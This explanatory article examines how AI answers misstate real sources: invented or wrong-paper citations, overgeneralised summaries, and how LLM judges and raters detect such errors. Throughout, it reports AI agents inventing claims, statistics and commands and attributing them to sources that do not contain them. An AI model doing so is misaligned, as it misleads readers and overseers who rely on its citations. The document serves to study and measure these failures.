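# Measuring subtle misreadings that only domain experts can detect in AI answers

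## How a subtle misreading differs from an invented citation

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often cite documents that are supposed to support their statements. An *invented citation* refers to a work that does not exist. In a *subtle misreading*, the work is real and on the right subject, but the answer misstates its findings plausibly enough that most readers would accept it. A minute with a search engine will usually expose an invented citation, but detecting a subtle misreading may take a domain expert, someone with training and working experience in the specific field of the answer. Developers train and monitor their models partly with ratings from people, many of whom lack this background and cannot mark down errors they don't notice.

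### How a model comes to cite something

An invented citation arises most simply when a model writes a reference from memory, without checking a catalogue. Training on a vast body of text sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and the model can produce a reference from them as it produces any other phrase. The authors, year and journal look right because they follow the pattern of real references.

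Most systems now supply the model with documents. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on text with traceable evidence and sorted the methods by when the sources enter. Of the methods that used outside sources, 58% used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for relevant passages and gives them to the model before it writes. In another 18%, the model wrote first and the system then looked for a source to fit each claim. The rest either took documents directly from the user or let the model decide to search partway through an answer.

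A deep research agent searches many times and then writes a long report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) summarises the common design as a cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising, and OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) promised reports built from hundreds of online sources in tens of minutes. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) formally describes a search tool that returns the title, address and a snippet of each hit, and a separate fetch tool that returns the page itself. An agent that searches but never fetches can therefore cite a paper after seeing only its title and a snippet. Some designs also split the work among several models. Anthropic's research agent has one sub-agent for citations and others for searching, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple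 AI agents*.

Readers take a citation as assurance that the cited work exists and provides *source support*, meaning that the work, read in full, backs the claim attached to it. Most also assume that the claim came from the work. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested that last assumption in *Cited but Unused*. They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, typically a date, with a false one and asked the model the same question again. If the model still gave the original fact, it must have had it from memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those remembered claims still carried a citation. The rates depend on the set-up (for one model they ran from 4.6% to 16.3% as the false date moved further from the true one), and frontier models may behave differently. But when a model recalls a finding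 and then picks a paper to cite for it, no step in that process checks the finding against the paper.

### One trial, seven false citations

To tell the varieties apart, suppose researchers gave 400 middle-aged adults either a new drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Blood pressure fell by 4 mmHg more on the drug, and the researchers reported no difference in heart attacks. The paper's abstract gives the ages and the blood pressure result, but the heart attack result appears only in a table of side effects near the end.

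A second made-up study illustrates one of the errors. Researchers asked 10,000 adults about their habits, followed them for ten years and counted 20% fewer strokes among those who took regular evening walks. The researchers didn't assign anyone to walk, and healthier people may simply walk more.

| Error | What the AI's answer contains | The least a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented paper | The 4 mmHg result, credited to a paper that nobody wrote | A link check or a catalogue search |
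| Wrong paper | The 4 mmHg result, with a working link to a study of knee surgery | The title or abstract |
| Wrong number | "The drug lowered blood pressure by 14 mmHg" | The abstract |
| Population widened | "The drug lowers blood pressure in adults of all ages" | The abstract to see the mismatch, knowledge of the field to judge how much it matters |
| Blood pressure turned into heart attacks | "The drug prevents heart attacks" | The full text |
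| Association turned into cause | "Evening walks cut the risk of stroke by 20%" | The full text, and some training in how studies work |
| Overturned result | "The drug lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg", although larger trials have since found no effect | Knowledge of the field |

A link check tests only whether an address or identifier leads to a real document. It takes little effort and is still needed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models supplied with real search results fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they gave. People still often skip the check. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid references in computer science, 76.7% of peer reviewers did not inspect references thoroughly.

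The study of knee surgery passes the link check. This is a *wrong-paper citation*, a reference to a real work that does not support the claim, often because it is about something else. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports a similar, actual case in which a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine was linked to an eye study. Reading the title is enough to catch such an error.

A glance is not enough to check the claim about heart attacks. High blood pressure does contribute to heart attacks, so the inference from one to the other seems safe, and nothing in the abstract contradicts it. But a patient reader who opens the full paper will see in the table that the two groups did not differ.

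The reverse claim, "The trial showed that the drug does not prevent heart attacks," is also wrong. But it is close to what the researchers reported, and the same patient reader checking the same table would probably approve it. If about 5 in every 1,000 people of this age have a heart attack in a year, 400 people followed for 12 weeks would be expected to have about 0.5 heart attacks in total. The trial was therefore far too small and too short to tell whether the drug prevents heart attacks. People who read trials for a living can see this without secret information because they habitually ask how many events a trial could have recorded.

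These errors differ in how much expertise a reader needs to detect them once the source is open. Anyone with enough time can find the wrong number and the error about heart attacks prevented. Recognizing the error in the "does not prevent" sentence takes expertise, even with the right table in view. The evening walks error takes less expertise, since a statistician or a good undergraduate in any science would know why an observational study cannot establish a cause. The mismatch in the widened population is plain from the abstract, but judging whether it is an error worth flagging takes medical knowledge, because the answer depends on whether such drugs behave differently in the old or the very young.

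Citing an overturned result is a different sort of failure, because the answer reports its source correctly. A check that compares the sentence with the paper will pass it. Baethge and Jergas (2025) point out in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* that a quotation can be accurate and the quoted fact still compromised if the work behind it is not valid. A retraction notice would alert any careful checker, but fields mostly drop results without issuing one.

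### "Only an expert could catch it"

That phrase is a claim to be tested, because what looks like a difference in knowledge may be a difference in time, access or prompting. A layperson with a free afternoon could look up how common heart attacks are at age 50, do the multiplication above and reach the expert's conclusion, but a rater with five minutes per answer will not. If the full text is behind a paywall, the expert has only the abstract too, though an expert may suspect from experience alone that a 12-week trial cannot show much about heart attacks. The question put to the rater also matters a great deal, because "Is this answer accurate?" leaves the rater to think of the weak point, while "Did this trial have enough heart attacks to compare the groups?" identifies it.

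Published opinions differ on how hard reference errors are to detect. Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, hold that finding them is slow and often requires domain expertise. Baethge and Jergas, after reviewing dozens of studies in medicine, call double-checking "often straightforward". The two views can be reconciled. Baethge and Jergas work in psychiatry and neurology departments, so they are describing how the task looks to people with medical training, and many of the errors in the studies they reviewed are plain ones, such as a wrong count or a source on another subject. A fair test of whether expertise matters would give experts and non-experts the same statements, sources, time and instructions, so that only their knowledge differed.

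Such a test needs numbers for what a rater catches. The *detection rate*, also called sensitivity and written *s*, is the share of flawed statements that the rater flags. The *false-alarm rate*, written *f*, is the share of sound statements that the rater wrongly flags. Suppose a rater reads 100 statements, of which 20 are flawed:

| | Rater flags it | Rater passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed statements | 12 | 8 | 20 |
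| Sound statements | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Here the detection rate *s* is 12/20 = 0.60 and the false-alarm rate *f* is 8/80 = 0.10. Neither rate means much alone, since a rater who flags everything has a detection rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1. The share of flawed statements also matters. At the same rates but with only 5 flawed statements in 100, the rater would on average catch 3 errors and raise nine or ten false alarms.

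To compute *s* and *f*, a study must already know which statements are flawed. Often it does not, and its authors report how far two raters agree with each other. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. *Kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share that chance would give, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

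so that full agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Treat the answer key in the table as a second rater. The two agree on 12 + 72 = 84 statements, so *p*ₒ = 0.84. Each flags 20% and passes 80%, so chance alone would give 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is then 0.16/0.32 = 0.50. A rater who passed all 100 statements would agree with the key on 80 of them and score a kappa of 0.

Kappa between two human raters measures only their consistency. If two raters both flag exactly the 20 statements in the table's first column, their kappa is 1, even though each has missed 8 of the 20 errors. Two people without medical training will likewise look like reliable graders if they both approve the sentence about heart attacks.

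### The classes in BibAgent

Several research groups have drawn up lists of what can go wrong between a sentence and its source. The most systematic recent one comes from Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BibAgent*, who built a system to detect bad citations in scientific papers. They use five classes, each with a test question, and a checker takes them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure:

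1. Attribution and traceability: could a reader locate the right source and author from the reference?
2. Citation validity: is the source itself unfit to serve as evidence, for example because a journal has retracted it?
3. Content misrepresentation: does the source, read in context, actually contain the claim?
4. Scope extrapolation: does the sentence carry a valid conclusion beyond the people, setting or task it holds for?
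5. Evidence characterisation: do the study's design and statistics bear out the kind and strength of evidence claimed?

The made-up examples fit the categories fairly well. The invented paper fails on traceability and the overturned result on validity. The wrong number and the prevented heart attacks misrepresent content, "adults of all ages" extrapolates scope, and the evening walks mischaracterise evidence. The wrong paper is harder to classify. Li and colleagues count an irrelevant source as content misrepresentation but a result credited to the wrong paper as an attribution failure, and a true claim that links to a paper on knee surgery is arguably both. The fixed order also leaves some misreadings uncounted, because a paper that is both retracted and misread is recorded only as a validity error.

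They also separate surface errors, which a single passage of the source can refute, from deep errors, which a checker can refute only by combining the paper's wider context, limitations and caveats. This distinction is useful, but it concerns how much of the source a checker has to read, not how much they have to know beforehand. The misreading about prevented heart attacks would be a surface error because one table refutes it, even though a hurried reader would never reach that table.

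To see whether people could apply the classes, Li and colleagues had three experts in the relevant field label each of 500 deliberately false citations that a language model had written and specialists had vetted. Average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.73, conventionally considered substantial agreement. This shows that specialists can name an error when they see the decisive excerpt from the source next to the citing passage, as these experts did. It doesn't show whether they could find the error themselves in a forty-page paper.

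### The same errors in human writing

Scholars misread their sources long before language models existed, and researchers have counted the resulting errors since the 1980s. They distinguish *citation errors*, such as a misspelt name or a wrong page number, from *quotation errors*, in which the cited work does not support the claim, whether quoted or paraphrased. In a typical study, people who know the specialty take a sample of references from its journals and compare each cited paper with the sentence that cites it. Ideally, two of them do this independently.

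In the newest meta-analysis, Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 such studies from medicine, covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimated that 16.9% of quotations were incorrect (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors accounted for 8.0% of quotations and minor errors for 7.8%. Another 5.3% were secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a finding from an earlier paper. These figures come from different subsets of the studies and do not add up to the total. The error rate has not changed in forty years. In the seven studies that measured agreement between raters, kappa averaged 0.73.

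A major error seriously misrepresents the source, and a minor one is an inaccuracy too small to undo the author's point. Baethge and Jergas take their examples from a 1985 study by De Lacey and colleagues. In the major error, one author stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mention the condition. In the minor one, another author wrote of "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The scale measures how serious an error is, not how easy it is to notice. Anyone can see that a paper does not mention Korsakoff's syndrome, so some of the 8.0% would count here as wrong-paper citations, and the pooled rate of major errors cannot be used as a rate of subtle misreadings.

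The figure of one in six is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere between 5% and 46%. The rate also depends on the denominator. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, pointed out that most studies divided their errors by the number of references checked, although an article may quote one reference several times, and that dividing by quotations gives a lower rate. In their first pooled analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) arrived at 25.4%. Recalculating the rate for those older studies with estimated counts of quotations gives 17.0%, so almost all of the apparent improvement since 2015 comes from the change in denominator.

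A paper's authors are presumably the people best placed to recognise a misreading of it. For *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) showed 2,648 authors a real passage that cited their work. Of these authors, 16.6% did not consider the citation appropriate, which is very close to the pooled figure. When asked whether their article supported the statement, 62.4% said it did so fully and 29.5% partially, while 6.5% called it unrelated and 1.6% contradictory. Only about 2% of the authors invited took part, so the similarity between the two figures may be partly luck. The comments are more informative because they match the made-up examples. One author had described a strong correlation, which the citing paper presented as causation. Another had shown that certain immune cells clear debris only in young settings, and the citing paper omitted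 that restriction.

Authors disagree about where misreading begins, even when the cited work is their own. Among those who thought the citing article oversimplified their work, 43.7% still judged the citation appropriate. A one-sentence summary has to leave things out, so researchers who count misreadings must decide how much omission to tolerate and disclose that limit.

Misreadings can also spread from paper to paper. *Stepwise surgical management of rectal foreign bodies*, a systematic review, examined how later publications used the field's most-cited analysis of when extraction without surgery fails. Four publications listed factors such as the size of the object as predictors of failure, although the analysis had reported them as non-significant. One of the four also misreported a 10 cm measure of the object as a distance inside the body. Three other publications quoted the analysis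 correctly.

Invented references are still rare in journals compared with misreported sources. An audit in *The Lancet*, summarised in Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026), found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, or about one in 24,000. Roughly one quotation in six misreports its source to some degree. The two rates cover different periods, and invention is growing fast. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that 1 in 2,828 papers had at least one invented reference in 2023, compared with 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

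## Automated checks of whether cited sources support the claims

A deep research agent can put more than a hundred links into one answer, and few readers will open them all. Researchers have therefore automated the checking with an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. They give the judge a claim and its cited source, and ask whether the source supports the claim. LLM judges can process tens of thousands of citations this way, but it is harder to establish whether they detect subtle misreadings, because few studies have had specialists check the verdicts.

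### The procedure

Most of these studies follow the same steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, usually sentences or parts of sentences.
2. Pair each claim with the citations attached to it.
3. Fetch the cited page or paper and extract its text.
4. Give the claim and the text to an LLM judge, which returns a verdict such as "supported", "partially supported" or "not supported".
5. Have people judge a sample of the same pairs and measure how often they agree with the LLM judge.

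*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of this procedure to medical answers. Its system, SourceCheckup, had GPT-4 write a question from each of 1,200 web pages, then put the questions to five models. GPT-4 split the replies into statements. For example, one reply said that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain genetic make-up develop iron-overload disease. GPT-4 turned this into two statements, since a source might support one figure and not the other. It was often unclear which link a model meant for which statement, so GPT-4 checked every statement against every source in the same reply and counted it as supported if at least one source supported it.

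Errors in the checking procedure can look like errors by the model. In OpenBioRQ, the benchmark of biomedical questions behind the eye-study example, Jeong found that about 11% of the extracted "claims" were only fragments of references, which the judge marked "not supported" by default because there was nothing to assess. An early attempt to fetch the cited papers also counted papers as missing when the database had rejected requests because too many were arriving at once. This overstated the rate of invented citations more than tenfold. Jeong corrected both problems before publishing the rates below.

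### SourceCheckup and its physicians

Three physicians examined 284 of SourceCheckup's statement-source pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict on 88.0% of pairs, while the physicians agreed with each other on 85.2% on average. Comparing GPT-4 with individual physicians is fairer. GPT-4 agreed with them on 81% to 88% of pairs, about as often as they agreed with each other. In a separate check, physicians confirmed GPT-4's verdict on 105 of 110 statements it had called unsupported.

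This judge's flags were therefore usually right. But a sample of flagged statements excludes the flawed statements that the judge passed, so it cannot give the detection rate *s*. Subtle misreadings are the errors a judge is most likely to pass. The 284 pairs did include statements the judge had accepted, but Wu and colleagues summarised the pairs as raw agreement, which does not separate missed errors from false alarms.

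Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 questions in the published version of *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, producing 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the figures are a baseline rather than a current estimate.

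In the 2024 preprint, web search nearly eliminated invented links, but many claims were still unsupported. The four models without search gave links that opened only 41% to 69% of the time. With search, 99% of GPT-4's links opened, yet about 31% of its statements still had no supporting source.

But much of that 31% of unsupported statements may not be misreading. GPT-4 with search cited no sources in more than 20% of its responses, and a statement without a source cannot count as supported. If those responses were about as long as the others, they would account for roughly two-thirds of the unsupported statements.

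Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article by four of the researchers, describes two real misreadings. One answer said that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, and cited a source that had concluded the opposite. Another recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. A reader who did not know that the two types need different doses would see that the source was about defibrillators and miss the error.

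### How many references models still invent

Some AI systems still invent web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* counts an address as invented if it fails to open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has no copy of it. The range of 3% to 13% given earlier is based on this test. In total, 5% to 18% of addresses failed to open, including those of pages that once existed but have since gone offline. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

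The two deep research agents in the test invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for eight models that ran a simpler search. Google's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%, so a long report can have few invented links. In a second set of questions, written by experts, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links that failed to open was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

When the researchers gave models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already found to be dead, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. Even after these corrections, a working link may lead to a page that does not support the claim.

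### Real papers that do not support the claim

Jeong built OpenBioRQ from 12,553 biomedical questions that research has not settled. Because the questions have no answer key, a model cannot do well by reproducing an expected source. Three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) researched the questions using ten biomedical databases and produced 4,863 citations in total. Only about 35 of these, or 0.7%, did not lead to a real record.

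GLM-5.1 then judged 4,649 real citations and found that 15.9% did not support the claim at all. Claude Opus 4.7, a judge from a different company, put the share at 10.6%. The kappa between the two judges was 0.755 on a sample of 118 citations. The pooled rate mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which supplied more than 70% of the citations and had a rate of 13.1%. Qwen3.6 had a rate of 20.2%. GLM-5.1 had a rate of 56.7%, based on its own judgments of only 97 citations. It may have judged its own citations too leniently, because Claude Opus 4.7 put that rate at 64.9% despite being more lenient than GLM-5.1 on the other two models.

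Jeong calls all of these wrong-paper citations, and the vaccine example shows how they differ from misreadings. When asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, the model correctly put efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 at about 91% and named the right trial. Its only error was the identifier, which led to the eye study.

Subtle misreadings would mostly fall under a third verdict, "partial", for papers that support some of a claim. This group is large, but estimates of its size vary. GLM-5.1 put 46.7% of the citations in it, and Claude Opus 4.7 put 28.1%. Jeong had 25 partial cases judged again under a stricter rule, which counted a source as non-supporting if it was tangential, covered the wrong population or pointed in the wrong direction. Ten moved to "not supported", and Jeong estimates from this that the overall rate of unsupported citations could be as high as about 25%. Twenty-five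 cases are too few to establish the rate, but readers without medical training tend to miss errors such as a source on the wrong population.

Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could not have checked the heart attack claims in the made-up blood pressure trial. Jeong repeated the check on 149 citations with the full text and found almost the same rate of non-support, 16.1%. This is reassuring about the overall rate but less so about individual verdicts, because changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

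Jeong's 15.9% is close to the one-in-six error rate for quotations in medical journals, but the similarity means little because the journal figure includes minor errors, while Jeong's excludes all partial cases.

#### The spot check

No domain expert has checked these verdicts. A non-expert author read the titles and abstracts for 50 citations without seeing the judges' decisions. The sample deliberately included many citations that the judges had rejected or disagreed on. The author marked 6 as wrong-paper citations, compared with 18 for GLM-5.1 and 11 for Claude Opus 4.7. Both judges had flagged 5 of the author's 6. Kappa with the author was 0.29 for GLM-5.1 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7, well below the 0.755 between the two judges.

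If GLM-5.1 was right about all 50 citations, the reader caught 5 of 18 bad ones, a detection rate of 0.28. If the reader was right, GLM-5.1 flagged 13 of 44 acceptable citations, a false-alarm rate of 0.30. Jeong says that the judges may be too strict or the reader may have accepted papers because they were on the right topic, and that only experts can decide which. Any study that checks a judge against people who do not know the field has the same problem, because a disagreement between them does not show who was wrong.

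#### Two comparisons

Jeong contrasts the 0.7% with a finding by Son and colleagues, who built a set of research-level mathematics problems called ResearchMath and found that almost 54% of references in mathematical writing were invented. Tools may explain the difference as much as the subject does, since Jeong's models could look up identifiers in databases.

For nearly 2,000 of the questions, a language model had written a "gold" answer to help draft the marking criteria. Almost all the papers cited in these answers existed, but in an audit of about 360 citations, roughly 74% did not support the claim. Jeong therefore refused to use the answers as a standard for citations. Training a model to match them would teach it to cite real papers for things they do not report.

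### Pages on the right topic

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) scored the citations of 14 models on whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant to the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. Scoring relevance and support separately distinguishes citations to irrelevant pages from citations to relevant pages that don't support the claim. The questions came from two existing sets of research tasks. The table gives results for seven of the models and adds the difference between their relevance and support scores.

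| Model | Link works | Page relevant | Claim supported | Relevant minus supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 18.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 22.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 33.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46.0 points |
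| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 48.5 points |

The last column gives a minimum. Of every 1,000 citations by Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the test, about 957 led to a relevant page and 768 to a page that supported the claim. If all 768 supporting pages were also judged relevant, 189 citations (18.9%) led to a relevant page that didn't support the claim. If the judge called some supporting pages irrelevant, the number is higher. Neither a link check nor a glance at the title would reveal the problem with these citations.

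The judge gave a score of 0 when the page contradicted the claim, when the page did not mention it, or when the judge was uncertain. A true claim that is missing from the cited page therefore scores the same as a reversed finding, so the 18.9% is not a rate of misreadings.

The judge's verdicts can also depend on how much of each page it received. For relevance, it received only the first 5,000 characters, about 800 words, which in a research paper might cover the abstract and part of the introduction. Onweller and colleagues don't state a limit for the support check. If the same limit applied, a correct claim drawn from page ten would count as unsupported. They calibrated this check by reviewing 50 to 100 verdicts by hand, but they don't report the rate of agreement.

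The rule for pairing claims with links also causes some failures. It pairs a link at the end of a passage with every uncited sentence before it, and each pair of sentence and link gets a separate verdict. If a sentence combines facts from three pages and cites all three, each page may fail because it supports only a third of the sentence. SourceCheckup was more lenient about links because it accepted a statement if any source in the reply supported it, but a single source still had to support the whole statement.

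#### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two models could call their search tools. Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, while support fell:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points. Onweller and colleagues attribute it to information overload, meaning that the more pages a model has to combine, the more easily it attaches a fact to the wrong one. This is plausible, but the pairing rule could also explain the fall. A model that has read more pages probably writes more sentences that combine several of them, and the rule penalises those sentences. The paper also doesn't report how many citations each percentage is based on, so the 16.7% in particular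 could rest on a small sample. The slower decline of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that the model's ability or citation style matters at least as much as the amount of searching.

### Where a claim drifts from its source

A score for the finished report cannot show where an error began. Many deep research systems divide the work among several models, or agents. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares each agent's sentences with the material that agent received, rather than with the original web pages, which makes it possible to trace a faulty sentence back to the agent that introduced the error.

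One example concerns a US Space Force office for activity between the Earth and the Moon. The searcher agent summarised several pages and added a claim found in none of them, that the office would share its tracking data in joint databases. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the URLs of two of those pages. The orchestrator condensed the notes accurately and kept the links. The final sentence cited three real articles about the right office, and the last two agents had faithfully reported what they were given.

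In another case, a researcher invented a procedure, with commands, for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud service and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator reduced it to a vague remark about scheduled limits, which was harder to test because an engineer could no longer run the commands and see them fail.

Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source systems on 20 questions, with up to about 200 sentences per agent. These are the shares of sentences in which each agent introduced an error:

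| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising web pages | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting the report (separate agent) | none | 61.6% | none |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The first row suggests that models have more trouble combining sources than condensing a single source. AI-Q's summaries cover all the pages found by a search, while the other two systems summarise one page at a time. However, the systems also use different models, so the difference may not come only from how they summarise. AI-Q uses a small model for its research notes and a much stronger one for its final report, while TrajectoryKit uses a single small model throughout.

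Hirsch and colleagues count two kinds of error, hallucinations, which are claims that the agent's material did not fully support, and well-founded claims with missing or incomplete citations. In AI-Q, only about 31% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations. The rest were citation errors, mostly made by the orchestrator. In TrajectoryKit, 95% were hallucinations, often an exact statistic that the orchestrator had made up and attributed to a source that did not contain it. Two systems with equally poor support scores could therefore need different fixes.

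Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to 69.6%, and replacing the research notes with passages copied from the sources raised it to 69.7%. Neither of these simple changes lowered the overall quality of the reports.

Hirsch and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5 mini, by having graduate students classify 50 sentences from AI-Q. The judge's label matched the students' final verdict on 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. The students compared the sentences with the agents' notes and did not open the original sources, so their task required careful reading more than knowledge of space policy or cloud computing.

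### Missing support and distortion

Most automated checks don't distinguish between a claim that goes beyond its source and one that distorts it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates them better. The study tested 14 models on 222 clinical questions based on four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and required them to attach a word-for-word quote from the guidelines to every claim. A judge then read the question, claim and quote, and labeled the claim as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted.

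Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. Almost all the other claims had partial support, and only 0.3% had a quote that gave no support or contradicted them. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. So for nearly half its claims, the model had read the necessary evidence but quoted too little of it.

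After the second search, 12.9% of Claude Opus 5's claims had an accurate quote but still lacked full support. Most misreadings, if there are any, would be in this group, along with details the model added from memory and claims whose evidence the search missed. The figure suggests that the raw rate of unsupported claims can be several times higher than the rate of distortion. It may not apply to research papers, because guidelines state their recommendations directly, while the meaning of a trial often depends on its design.

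Even "partial support" covers very different errors. "The drug lowers blood pressure in adults of all ages" would probably get that label, since the made-up trial supports the effect but not the age range. So would a sentence that reports the trial correctly but adds the name of the hospital, which the source doesn't give.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

There is little evidence that more capable judges solve this problem. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with deliberate errors. For example, one pair cited a calculus textbook for the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, although the textbook defines it as an infinite one. On factual support, the judges' kappas with the reference labels ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. The most expensive judge had the highest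 kappa, but the differences between judges on this task were within the margin of error.

The reference labels began as votes by six language models, which a human reviewer then checked. The models disagreed about factual support in 115 cases, and the reviewer decided those. Individual models' votes matched the reviewer's decision in 43% to 67% of these cases. Some mismatches were inevitable, because models that disagree cannot all be right, but no single model was reliable on the difficult cases.

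The unanimous cases are more troubling for detecting subtle misreadings. If all six models accept the same misreading, only the reviewer can catch it, and the topics ranged from Pokémon to neurology, so no reviewer would be an expert in all of them.

If a trial found no significant difference, a judge with the full text may well, like a lay reader, accept the sentence "The trial showed that the drug does not prevent heart attacks". If judges from two companies both accept such sentences, kappa between them will be high even though both are wrong. Jeong acknowledges the risk that two unrelated model families share a bias. The risk is presumably greater when the same model writes and judges, as in part of the study by Hirsch and colleagues, where GPT-5 mini both wrote MS-Agent's research notes and graded them. A model that takes "no significant difference" to mean "no effect" when it writes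 will probably read the phrase the same way when it grades.

Measuring how often this happens requires statements whose correct verdict is known in advance. Adding more judges of the same kind is not enough. DeepFact, a benchmark, takes this approach by using planted errors to test expert graders.

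## Distortion when a model summarises a paper it has been given

Giving a model a single paper to summarise rules out most citation problems, because the model has no references to invent or mix up. Anything in the summary that the paper doesn't support is then either a misreading or an addition from memory. Without a supplied source, these errors are mixed with citation errors. In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, reviewers of AI-written synopses of myeloma research found both nonexistent studies and misreadings of real ones. For instance, LLaMA stated that patients tolerated one drug combination better than another, which the trial had not shown.

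### Claims broader than the source

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, plus 100 full medical articles. Two experts in corpus analysis and science communication looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in each text:

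| Kind | Original abstract | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic claim, which drops limits such as the population studied | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, more had symptomatic blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin | LLaMA 3.3 70B: enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after hip or knee replacement |
| Present tense in place of past | Among women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes | ChatGPT-4o: every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" |
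| Recommendation in place of description | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in people who already have heart disease | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach for these patients |

A summary counted as overgeneralised if it contained at least one such conclusion and its source contained none. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them, and kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. These are the shares of 100 medical abstracts that the more recent models overgeneralised:

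| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |

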